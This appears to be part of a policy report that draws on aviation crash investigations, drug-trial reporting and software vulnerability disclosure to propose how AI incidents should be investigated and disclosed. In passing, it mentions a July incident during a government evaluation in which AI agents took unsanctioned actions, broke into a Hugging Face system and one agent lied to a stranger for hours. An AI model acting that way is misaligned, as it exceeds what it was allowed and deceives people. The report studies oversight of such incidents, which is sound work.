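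The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a role in the crash, and France's BEA had similar complaints about the report, which suggests that the NTSB was not simply defending an American company. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so it had little commercial reason to help Boeing. The BEA objected that Ethiopia's probable cause and contributing factors all concerned MCAS. It wanted the report to add, among other things, that the crew had not followed the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed, and had left the thrust too high. It also criticised the airline for relying solely on an electronic document system to tell pilots about MCAS, without checking whether they had understood.

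AI evaluators should take seriously the BEA's complaint that Ethiopia had removed the parts of the cockpit transcript that showed the first officer's difficulties. He had only 300 hours of flying experience, and the BEA thought events had overwhelmed him. Readers of the published extract could not have noticed the omission, but the BEA knew what was missing because it had taken part in the investigation since the beginning. Jurkovic and colleagues were in a similar position to the BEA when they read both versions of Anthropic's risk report.

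Ethiopia had its own interests, since its investigation bureau answers to the transport ministry and the state owns the airline. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) described Ethiopia's final report as placing the blame solely on Boeing. Some of the changes that made the report worse from the Americans' point of view came only after they had commented. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* noted that the final text attributed the sensor failure to an unexplained electrical fault and did not mention the testing that pointed to a bird strike.

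In this case, Ethiopia broke the duty to amend or append with little consequence, because ICAO could not make it reprint the report. The objections still reached the public because two governments published them on their own websites. But someone who downloads only the official report gets the wrong version of the American comments and no warning that a better one exists. For AI, the obvious precaution is to let the developer publish its own objection at the same time as the evaluator's report, whether or not the evaluator appends it.

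### Tesla in 2018: expelled, and free to talk

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X equipped with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Annex 13 did not apply because this was a road accident, but the NTSB also uses the party system in road investigations and made Tesla a party.

Tesla soon released crash data. On 6 April, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt phoned Elon Musk to explain the rules, and Musk told him that Tesla wanted to stay in the investigation. Around 10 April, Tesla issued another statement, which the NTSB (2018) called incomplete and speculative about the cause. The next day, Sumwalt told Musk that Tesla was no longer part of the investigation.

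Tesla told the public that it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that it did so to preempt its removal. As quoted in Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*, Tesla objected that the party agreement barred it from releasing information about Autopilot, a restriction it believed "fundamentally affects public safety negatively". A company may know something that drivers need to hear now, but Tesla's argument is considerably weaker because it had used its freedom to speak largely to blame the dead driver.

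The dispute over the ban on releasing information exposed the rule's main weakness. Once removed from the investigation, Tesla lost its inside access but could say whatever it liked. A company that cares more about this week's headlines than about the final report may prefer this. The NTSB partly protected the record by putting Sumwalt's letter in the public docket, so readers can check Tesla's version of its departure against a dated account of two phone calls.

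The NTSB continued its investigation without Tesla as a party. In 2020 it concluded that Autopilot had steered the car into the dividing area between lanes, and that Huang had not reacted, probably because a phone game distracted him and he relied too much on the system. Expelling Tesla evidently did not lead the NTSB to blame only the car.

### Boeing in 2024: kept in, but cut off

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in flight near Portland, Oregon. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later. By March the NTSB had to remind the company of its duty to protect investigative information.

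On 25 June, Boeing executive Elizabeth Lund held a press briefing about quality and discussed the accident. The NTSB had not known about the briefing and accused her of releasing non-public information and speculating about causes. Some of what she said was inaccurate or new to the investigators. A week earlier, Boeing's chief engineer had said that a different event, involving a Southwest Airlines aircraft, had "nothing to do with design or manufacturing". The NTSB was still investigating that event and had not ruled out either design or manufacturing as a cause.

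Two days after Lund's briefing, the NTSB sanctioned Boeing and made the dispute public in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party to the investigation and kept all its duties, but lost access to the information the NTSB produced. It could not question witnesses at the August hearing, and the NTSB planned to subpoena Boeing's own witnesses.

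This seems a better sanction than Tesla's. The NTSB considered expelling Boeing but kept it under the agreement, so Boeing lost the benefits of being a party and still could not speak freely about the investigation. The sanction depends on the NTSB's legal powers, such as the subpoena, which let it obtain evidence even if the company does not cooperate.

Boeing apologised and, according to Swezey in *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*, said that its comments were meant to make clear its responsibility for the accident. If so, the NTSB punished Boeing for a briefing that was at least partly an admission of responsibility. The agency argued that an investigation must speak "with one voice", because wrong information confuses people and investigators then have to correct it. It also complained that Lund had made the investigation sound like a hunt for the individual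 who worked on the door plug. That complaint is fair, because workers who expect such a hunt will be less forthcoming.

But the NTSB somewhat weakened the separation between safety and blame when it reported the disclosure to the Department of Justice. Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024) noted that the department's fraud division was investigating whether Boeing had breached a 2021 settlement that had spared it criminal charges over the two fatal MAX crashes. A company that sees investigators coordinating with prosecutors may well tell the investigators less next time.

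The resulting public record was fairly good. Boeing's remarks remained public, but so did a three-page letter stating which kinds of information the company had released and why the NTSB objected. Neither gave readers a line-by-line correction, because the NTSB would not discuss unverified facts before its report.

### What AI testing lacks

AISI would soon run into trouble if it investigated incidents this way, because it has none of the NTSB's legal backing. It can ask a developer to keep quiet, but it has very little power to enforce the request. Boeing could not end the door plug investigation by walking out, whereas a developer that AISI sanctioned for talking to the press could decline to submit its next model, as Anthropic did in September 2026 for other reasons.

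AI also has no proper equivalent of a flight recorder. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, investigators take control of them, and any country that holds recorder data must hand it over without delay. AISI, by contrast, had only summaries of some of Mythos 5's reasoning when it wrote its August report, and the developer held part of the record. As a start on this problem, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that developers and deployers should keep for investigators, including activity logs and details of the tools an agent used.

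Cockpit audio stays secret to protect the pilots recorded on it. The case for withholding a model's reasoning rests instead on trade secrets and the privacy of anyone the model mentions, so an investigator could reasonably publish much more of a model's reasoning than of a cockpit recording.

The third thing missing is an investigator that had no part in the incident. The NTSB does not operate the aircraft it investigates, but AISI investigated its own test, which would be hard to defend under ICAO's independence rule.

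Not every aviation rule would improve how AI incidents are disclosed. The NTSB bans party statements until its final report, which often takes a year or more. If a similar ban had applied to AI in July 2026, OpenAI could not have disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on its own, and Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did. Aviation can cope with the delay because investigators can issue urgent safety recommendations at any stage, and because the same aircraft type will still be flying when the report comes out. An AI model may have been replaced twice by then, so a late report would be less useful.

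A ban would also have blocked or delayed Anthropic's replays. Copying aviation's order of events would make more sense. The developer's engineers would help establish the facts, leave while the evaluator analyzes them, and then write a submission. AISI and Anthropic instead compared findings throughout.

### An NTSB for AI?

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for independent oversight of algorithms, and he later argued for a National Algorithms Safety Board similar to the NTSB. The July incident would have suited such a board, which could have investigated both Mythos 5 and AISI. METR's planned review is a private substitute that requires the consent of everyone under review.

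The United States tried something similar for computer security, and it went badly. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts modeled on the NTSB. The board published a scathing report on security failures at Microsoft, but it could not issue subpoenas, and its industry members could come from a competitor of the company under review. The department could also end the board's work at will, and in January 2025 it dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

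A law would help, but only partly. Congress created the NTSB by law, and President Trump still removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

RAND's objection should most worry anyone who wants to copy the NTSB for AI. Aviation has thousands of engineers outside Boeing and Airbus, in airlines, universities and regulators, and the NTSB still relies on the parties. Far fewer people outside the leading AI developers know how those companies train their models. A new AI board would probably recruit from the companies it investigates or borrow their staff, and for its first few years it might understand a model mainly through the developer's explanations.

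Jurisdiction is another difficulty. Aviation has settled who investigates when an American aircraft crashes abroad, but both Britain and the United States would have had a claim to investigate the July incident. Britain was the operator's country, and the United States was the country of design and the home of the student who caught the attack. An American board would do little for AISI unless the two countries agreed on something like accredited representatives.

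AI incidents can also be harder to recognize than aircraft crashes. Anthropic failed to notice one of its own for about seven months. A board can investigate only what someone detects and reports, so creating one would also require a legal duty to report incidents.

Despite these objections, a board could start small, with a dozen permanent staff, a right to demand transcripts and no role in running tests. It could investigate only the few worst cases each year, leave the rest to evaluators and developers, and adopt ICAO's rule on comments from its first day.

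## Medicine: regulators' and sponsors' accounts of the same trials compared

Aviation has too few well-documented disputes between investigators and manufacturers to show how often a company's account leaves something out. In medicine, drug companies describe the same trials to regulators in confidence and to doctors and investors in public, and researchers have compared the two accounts for several hundred trials.

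### How news of a harm reaches the regulator

In a drug trial, the investigator, the doctor who treats the patients at one hospital or clinic, is usually the first person to record a harm. The sponsor, normally the company that owns the drug, pays for the trial and collects records from every site. The regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), receives safety reports during the trial and the full results when the company applies to sell the drug.

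An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. It is serious if, for example, it kills the patient, threatens their life or puts them in hospital. American rules set these deadlines:

- The investigator must tell the sponsor about a serious event immediately.
- If the event was fatal or life-threatening, unexpected and possibly due to the drug, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 7 calendar days of first hearing about it.
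- For other serious, unexpected reactions, the sponsor has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and the other investigators.

A reaction is "unexpected" if the drug's safety information doesn't already list it. The 15 days start only when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies, so the sponsor has some control over when the report is due.

In the July incident, AISI's role was like that of a trial investigator, with the developers as sponsors. AISI told OpenAI about the incident after six days, which would be late for an investigator.

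The system also depends on the investigator reporting the event. The FDA rejected Lykos Therapeutics' MDMA treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2024. According to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*, the agency's letter to the company focused partly on safety events that went unreported at two sites.

#### Why a committee sees what the sponsor can't

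Many large trials also have an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who can see which patients are taking the drug and which are taking a placebo. Most such trials are double-blind, so the patients and their doctors don't know, and the sponsor's staff normally don't either. Someone has to see the groups to tell whether the drug may be causing harm. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have heart attacks. If five were on the drug and five on placebo, there is little to worry about, but if nine were on the drug, the committee should probably recommend stopping the trial.

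The committee periodically reviews the unblinded results and advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. If the sponsor could see them too, it might end the trial when the results looked good or change what the trial measures, and the results could leak to investors. The sponsor sometimes unblinds a single patient to report an unexpected reaction, but this doesn't show how the two groups compare.

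The committee is not fully independent, since the sponsor usually appoints and pays its members. But it gives someone outside the company the evidence and a reason to examine it during the trial, whereas AISI had nobody watching its July runs live.

### What companies left out of their press releases

When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter explaining why. For years the FDA kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so the public had to rely on what the company chose to announce.

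In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared them with the companies' press releases. Their sample was all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter and press release into separate statements, sorted these into 64 subject categories, and looked for matches.

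| | In the FDA's letters | Matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher mortality in treated patients | 7 | 1 |

For 11 of the 61 letters, the company issued no press release, and for another 13 it issued one that matched nothing in the letter. In those 24 cases, a reader of the company's press releases would have learned none of the FDA's reasons.

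Companies were much more open about needing a new trial than about why they needed one. Investors would soon notice a new trial because it costs money and delays the product, but they had no way to discover a worrying death rate reported in a confidential letter.

False statements seem to have been less of a problem than omissions. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015), Lurie considered the statements in the press releases typically accurate but incomplete.

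*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) criticised the study by Lurie and colleagues for not assessing which of the 687 reasons were material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor. Karst and Torrente are lawyers who write for the industry's side of such disputes, though they weren't writing for a particular client here. Their objection to the 14% figure is fair, because a company could reasonably leave out a minor point, but it doesn't explain why six of seven companies failed to mention that more patients had died on their drug.

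Karst and Torrente also called the FDA "hardly unbiased", because it had wanted to publish these letters for years. A senior official used the study in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), writing that companies had not mentioned 85% of the agency's safety and efficacy concerns "when publicly announcing non-approvals". The percentage follows from the table, but it seems to include letters that companies never announced, so the share missing from actual announcements was probably somewhat lower.

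*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found even less disclosure. It examined 103 letters in which the FDA declined to begin a full review. Applicants disclosed only 16 of the letters and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons (5%). The researchers again worked for the FDA, but counting disclosed letters leaves little room for bias.

### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

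Doctors learn about drugs mostly from medical journals, where companies can leave out whole trials. Begley explained in *Antidepressants beware the file drawer effect* that a manufacturer had to give the FDA all its studies of a drug, but no law required anyone to publish them.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They used the FDA's files as the complete list of trials and searched for the matching journal articles.

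The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published in journals, 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive, and only three were reported in line with the FDA's judgment. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files.

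Trials went unpublished twice as often as they were written up misleadingly. An unpublished trial is also harder for a reader to notice than an article that plays down its main result, which a careful doctor might catch.

The drugs still outperformed placebo once the missing trials were added. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the earlier study in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They found that selective publication had inflated the older drugs' effect by 0.10 on a standard scale of the difference between drug and placebo. The update also covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients. The effect of these drugs was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the inflation was 0.05, half that for the older drugs.

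Transparent reporting of negative trials rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. In between, public registration of trials became mandatory in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report results. Eight of the 15 negative trials of the newer drugs still weren't reported transparently. Five of those eight were unpublished trials of a single drug, vilazodone, and none of the five had a public registry number. This gives some support to the idea that registration helped.

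But the improvement can't all be credited to the rules, because the newer trials were also about three times as large as the older ones, and a large trial is probably harder to hide.

### Adverse events missing from published trials

The published report of a trial may leave out harms. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 earlier comparisons of published and unpublished accounts of harms, mostly from drugs. The best of these compared two versions of the same trial, such as a journal article and the company's much longer report to regulators.

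In the typical matched comparison, 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. In the eleven studies that counted the events themselves, someone relying only on the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%. For serious events, the range was 2% to 100%.

Part of this has an innocent explanation, because a journal article is too short to list every minor event, such as a headache. But lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving out serious events. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared registry entries with journal articles for 202 trials. The registry entries gave all serious adverse events for each treatment group in 99% of trials, but the articles did so in only 63%. The registry's form has a field for serious events, so it is visible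 when an author leaves it blank.

Golder and colleagues looked at 20 analyses that pooled many trials. Adding unpublished data made the estimate of risk more precise in 15 of them but rarely changed its direction or statistical significance. They warned against taking much comfort from this, because 20 analyses is a very small sample and rare harms are difficult to detect even with complete data. Their sample may exaggerate how much the versions of a trial differ, because researchers who find a large gap between two versions are more likely to publish the comparison.

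### One harm in two documents: Study 329

The percentages don't show how a report can technically include a harm while obscuring it. The best-known case is Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with depression. The trial assigned 275 participants to paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant.

Suppose a teenager in the paroxetine group becomes suicidal. The harm passes through several hands before a doctor elsewhere reads about it:

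1. The investigator describes what happened on a case report form, the trial's record for that patient.
2. The company's staff translate the description into a standard term, so that they can count similar events together. In Study 329, suicidal thoughts and gestures went under "emotional lability", which to most doctors means rapid changes of mood.
3. The authors of the journal article add up the terms. Their 2001 article counted five such patients on paroxetine and mentioned suicidal thoughts only as an example, in brackets.
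4. The reader gets to the conclusion, which was that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis, *Restoring Study 329*, in the BMJ. They read the original case report forms for 34% of the participants. For example, they relabelled "mood lability" as "suicidality", according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*.

| | Journal article, 2001 | Reanalysis, 2015 |
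|---|---|---|
| Name of the harm | Emotional lability | Suicidal or self-injurious behaviour |
| Patients affected on paroxetine | 5 | 11 |
| Was the drug safe? | Generally well tolerated | The trial did not show it |
| Did the drug work? | Yes | The trial did not show it |

The difference between 5 and 11 is serious, but the label "emotional lability" probably did more damage. A parent would react very differently if told that five patients were suicidal.

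The names on the 2001 article also misled readers who trusted it because academics had signed it. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the drug company's report, with limited input from the named authors. The article credited her in the small print with "editorial assistance".

The reanalysis also warrants some caution. Classifying an event takes judgment, Le Noury and colleagues had forms for only about a third of the patients, and some of the team had previously advised lawyers suing the manufacturer. But anyone who disagrees with their labels can now argue about particular patients, which was impossible with only the 2001 article. This became possible 14 years after that article, and after a 2004 fraud lawsuit by New York's attorney general.

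### Contracts that let the sponsor read first

Sponsors often have a contractual right to see an article before the investigators submit it. A typical clause gives the company 30 to 60 days to comment, and sometimes more time to file a patent. Both are defensible, because the company may spot mistakes and publishing an invention before filing can forfeit the patent.

In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (JAMA, 2006), Gøtzsche and colleagues examined 44 protocols (the plans that fix a trial's methods in advance) for company-sponsored trials that a Danish ethics committee had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols constrained publication. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting articles disclosed the constraints. In 16 trials, the sponsor could also see results as they accumulated, which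 a data monitoring committee is supposed to prevent.

A larger study ten years later, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 (86%) the company could reject the manuscript or at least review it. This figure somewhat overstates the companies' power because it combines the right to reject with the much weaker right to comment. Of the 268 published articles, 197 did not report the agreement. In 18 cases, the authors suggested that they had been free to publish, although the protocol showed restrictions.

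Neither study shows how often sponsors used these rights to suppress a result. They may have used them rarely, since investigators who know that a company can block an article may write a milder one from the start. The two studies show that readers usually couldn't find out about these rights, which one honest sentence in each article would fix. AI testing agreements also contain review clauses, and METR describes its terms at the top of its reviews, which is better practice than most of these trials followed.

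### The FDA starts publishing its letters

The FDA had considered releasing its rejection letters since at least 2010, when an agency task force proposed doing so. It began in July 2025 with more than 200 letters from its archives. In September 2025 it released 89 more, for applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

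A company that writes a press release under this policy has to assume that readers will soon be able to compare it with the FDA's letter. In *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warned companies that investors could cite discrepancies in lawsuits. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the FDA also agreed to share non-public information with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors.

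Some companies apparently changed their behaviour. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* describes how Disc, a biotech company, published the FDA's letter when it announced that the agency had rejected its drug in February 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, and companies with less embarrassing letters are presumably more willing to post them. Repeating the 2015 comparison on letters sent since September 2025 would be a much better test.

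#### The trade secrecy objection

Companies have opposed publication mainly because the letters contain confidential business information. A letter can reveal how a company makes its drug, what its next trial will look like and what the FDA wants to see, all of which may save a competitor time. Karst and Torrente argued that the risk is real because companies already monitor public listings of certain trials to learn what their rivals are doing. In 2010, the industry said that releasing a letter without the company's permission would be illegal (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*).

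The usual reply to concerns about trade secrets is that the FDA can redact them and publish the rest. Most of what the public needs to know isn't about manufacturing. In the 2015 study, 87% of the letters cited a safety problem, an efficacy problem or both. A higher death rate is not a trade secret in any useful sense, even if the company would prefer not to disclose it.

*Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports a proposal by legal scholar Gabriela Lenarczyk and her colleagues for deciding what to redact from these letters. The company would mark each passage it wants removed, by page and line, and explain why it is secret. The FDA would then decide. The European Medicines Agency already works this way. If the redactions make a letter unreadable, the FDA would publish a short, neutral summary of its reasons.

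Requiring a separate justification for each deletion seems about right for AI incidents too. A developer would then find it hard to remove an embarrassing paragraph by calling the whole report sensitive. But the evaluator needs enough staff to judge the requests. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said a lack of such staff, rather than industry objections, had stopped him from publishing the letters.

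#### Pauses and legal doubts

In April 2026 the FDA stopped releasing complete response letters after the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned it on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that publication "contravenes decades of agency practice with no adequate explanation" (quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). It also asked the FDA to notify companies before publishing a letter, so that they could contest the redactions. The FDA confirmed the pause in July and released 14 letters days later. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases appeared to have stopped again.

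The demand for notice is reasonable and compatible with prompt publication if the notice period is short and fixed. The legal complaint is more serious. RAPS's *Expert* reports that Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, believes publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the FDA's own regulations. The FDA seems to have recognized this weakness, because it planned a rule to widen its discretion to release the letters. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*, the rule would also end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential.

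AISI is similarly secretive, since the British government won't say which models AISI is testing. AISI would do better to settle its publication rules in writing before the next incident than to announce a policy of openness and defend it afterwards. The FDA has far more legal power than AISI, yet one anonymous company's petition interrupted its releases for months.

### What carries over to AI incidents

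Omission is the most common distortion in all of these comparisons, and an ordinary reader can't detect it from the company's account alone. The August documents on the July incident are similar, in that the three organisations rarely contradicted each other but left out quite different things. An evaluator who only checks a developer's statement for false sentences will therefore miss most of the distortion. It is better to start from the evaluator's full findings and check which ones the developer mentioned.

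Releasing the source document lets outsiders make this comparison, but the document has to be close enough to the original events. The FDA's letters would expose an incomplete press release. They wouldn't necessarily have exposed the label "emotional lability", because a regulator who reads only the company's coded tables sees only the company's labels. Le Noury and colleagues needed the patients' forms to find that problem. The closest equivalent to those forms in AI is the transcript, along with the prompt and the settings. A summary stating that an agent "took unauthorised actions" can be accurate and still omit that the agent lied to a stranger for hours.

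Drug-trial statistics don't carry over well to AI incidents. A drug trial has a denominator (the number of patients who took the drug) and usually a comparison group who didn't take it. It also has a protocol that fixes in advance what the investigators will measure. If 12 of 400 patients on the drug and 3 of 400 on placebo have a stroke, everyone can at least agree on the arithmetic.

AISI reported its number of runs, but its count of unsanctioned actions depended on how it divided up the agents' activity. AISI hadn't written down in advance what would count as an unsanctioned action because it wasn't testing for them. Evaluators could partly fix this with little effort by adding a definition and a counting rule to every test plan, even for tests that measure only skill.

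Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can run the same case again, as AISI did with the worst July run. After an incident, they can use these replays to measure how often the same outcome occurs. However, the investigator chooses where to restart and what to change, so an evaluator and a developer can each honestly get a percentage that suits them.

Missing results are also harder to detect in AI than in medicine. Turner and colleagues could find the 23 absent trials because the law had made companies give the FDA every study. No one has a comparable list of AI tests. A developer may run thousands of internal evaluations, and a government evaluator sees only the models it receives. Comparing published accounts can therefore reveal missing details about a known incident, but not incidents that nobody disclosed. Even with compulsory registration, some trial results go unreported. In March 2026 the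 FDA had to remind more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers to report results as the law requires.

Finally, these studies treat the regulator's file as the correct version, which is mostly reasonable in medicine because the FDA didn't run the trials and has little reason to hide their failures. But AISI designed and ran the test that went wrong. If a researcher scored Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements against AISI's report, as Lurie and colleagues scored press releases against FDA letters, anything AISI had left out about its own conduct would not count as an omission. The comparison should score all three accounts against the transcripts and network records.

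## Software security: advance notice and publication deadlines

A public report about a security flaw in software can show attackers where to look, whereas an FDA letter about a drug's side effects can't be used to harm more patients. People who find software flaws therefore usually tell the company first and the public later. They have long disagreed about how long to wait, and several organisations have set deadlines that apply whether or not the company is ready.

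### From finder to public

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker can exploit. The person who discovers it is the finder, and the vendor is the company or open-source project that can fix it. Sometimes a coordinator passes messages between them, for instance when the vendor doesn't answer or when several vendors have the same flaw. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, as security researchers call the procedure, usually goes like this:

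1. The finder sends the vendor a private technical report, ideally with proof that the flaw is real.
2. If the vendor doesn't respond, the finder can ask for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor themselves.
3. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch, which is a corrected version of the faulty code.
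4. The vendor releases the patch.
5. The finder, the vendor or the coordinator publishes the details, and the flaw gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The embargo is the time between the private report and publication. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, is written mainly for vendors. It recommends that they give finders a clear way to report flaws, acknowledge the reports, and publish enough for users to judge their risk and protect themselves. It does not set a length for the embargo, so finders and coordinators have set their own.

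They have also had to decide what to do when a vendor disagrees. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC promises to post vendors' statements and not to hold one back "simply because it disagrees with our assessment". These statements are much like the appended comments in aviation, except that a vendor doesn't need a government to adopt its objection. If a vendor tells Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, that it won't fix something because the finding is invalid, the team publishes its report early, along with its assessment of the vendor's response.

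### The deadlines

In October 2000, CERT/CC announced a 45-day publication deadline, which it still uses (CERT/CC, 2000). Project Zero allows 90 days. If a fix is available to users within that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that people have time to install it. The security firm VulnCheck allows more time but no extensions. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out joining any vendor's programme that forbids publication or tries to control the firm's work.

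| | Normal limit | If attackers are already using the flaw | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Possibly sooner | Negotiable |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely fix | 7 days | Up to 14 days, if a fix is about to ship |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days | None |

Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019, since updated) reports that in more than a decade of doing this, many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. It had made larger exceptions in ten cases over its history.

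This record looks good, but it has no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Some of the speed may therefore have come from delaying work on other reports, which doesn't help users overall.

#### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week of sending it. Each announcement includes the recipient, the product concerned, the filing date and the date the 90 days run out (Willis, 2025). The technical details stay private until the usual date. Willis, who introduced the trial, describes the announcement as an alert that does not give attackers a blueprint.

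The trial's main purpose is to help companies that build on other companies' software. A chip maker may fix its driver months before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers, and Willis hoped that an early warning would prompt phone makers to ask for the fix.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list for the trial, was still running in November 2026 and showed 57 reports from that year that vendors had dealt with, in a median of 42 days. That median is somewhat too low, because more than 40 newer reports were still open and the slow ones among them will count only once vendors have dealt with them. The list can't yet show whether the trial has achieved its purpose, because it is unknown for 46 of the 57 reports when the fix first reached a user's device.

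Six flaws had passed the deadline unfixed. Five are in Google's own products, Android or Pixel phones, and two of those had been waiting since 17 March. So a team inside Google has been telling the public every week that Google is late. This is a better sign of independence than most written guarantees. The team could do this because it had committed to publishing the list before it knew whom the list would embarrass.

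### Why an embargo can be too long

If publication waits for a patch and there is no deadline, the vendor has less reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which sets an embargo in the public interest, and a vendor, which then decides when to release its patch. The vendor bears the full cost of rushing but only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it typically patches later than would be best overall. The coordinator can't order a patch, but it can press the vendor to release one sooner by shortening the embargo.

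A simplified version makes the trade-off visible. Suppose that the coordinator publishes on day *T* and the vendor patches on day *t*. Until publication, only attackers who found the flaw themselves can use it, and customers lose *a* per day. After publication more attackers join in and customers lose a larger amount, *b*, per day, until the patch arrives. Their total losses are:

*L* = *a* × (days until the patch or publication, whichever comes first) + *b* × (days from publication to the patch, if the patch comes later)

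Producing a patch in time *t* costs the vendor *k*/*t*, so a faster patch is more expensive. If the vendor bears only a share *s* of its customers' losses *L*, it chooses *t* to minimise *k*/*t* + *sL*, whereas the public interest is to minimise *k*/*t* + *L*.

This example uses invented numbers, in thousands of pounds: *a* = 1, *b* = 16, *k* = 2,500 and *s* = 1/4. With no deadline, the vendor minimises 2,500/*t* + *t*/4, which gives *t* = 100 days. The best date for everyone minimises 2,500/*t* + *t*, which gives 50 days. If the coordinator publishes immediately, the vendor feels losses of 4 per day instead of 1/4 and patches in 25 days. If the embargo lasts between 25 and 100 days, the vendor finishes on the last day, because each day of delay saves it more than the 1/4 it loses per day before publication but less than the 4 it would lose per day afterwards.

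| Embargo | Day of patch | Cost of rushing | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 25 days | 25 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| 50 days | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 90 days | 90 | 28 | 90 | 118 |
| No deadline | 100 | 25 | 100 | 125 |

Publishing a vulnerability immediately leads to the fastest patch but by far the worst overall result. The best embargo is 50 days, and the threat of publication is enough to prompt a patch, so no one has to carry it out.

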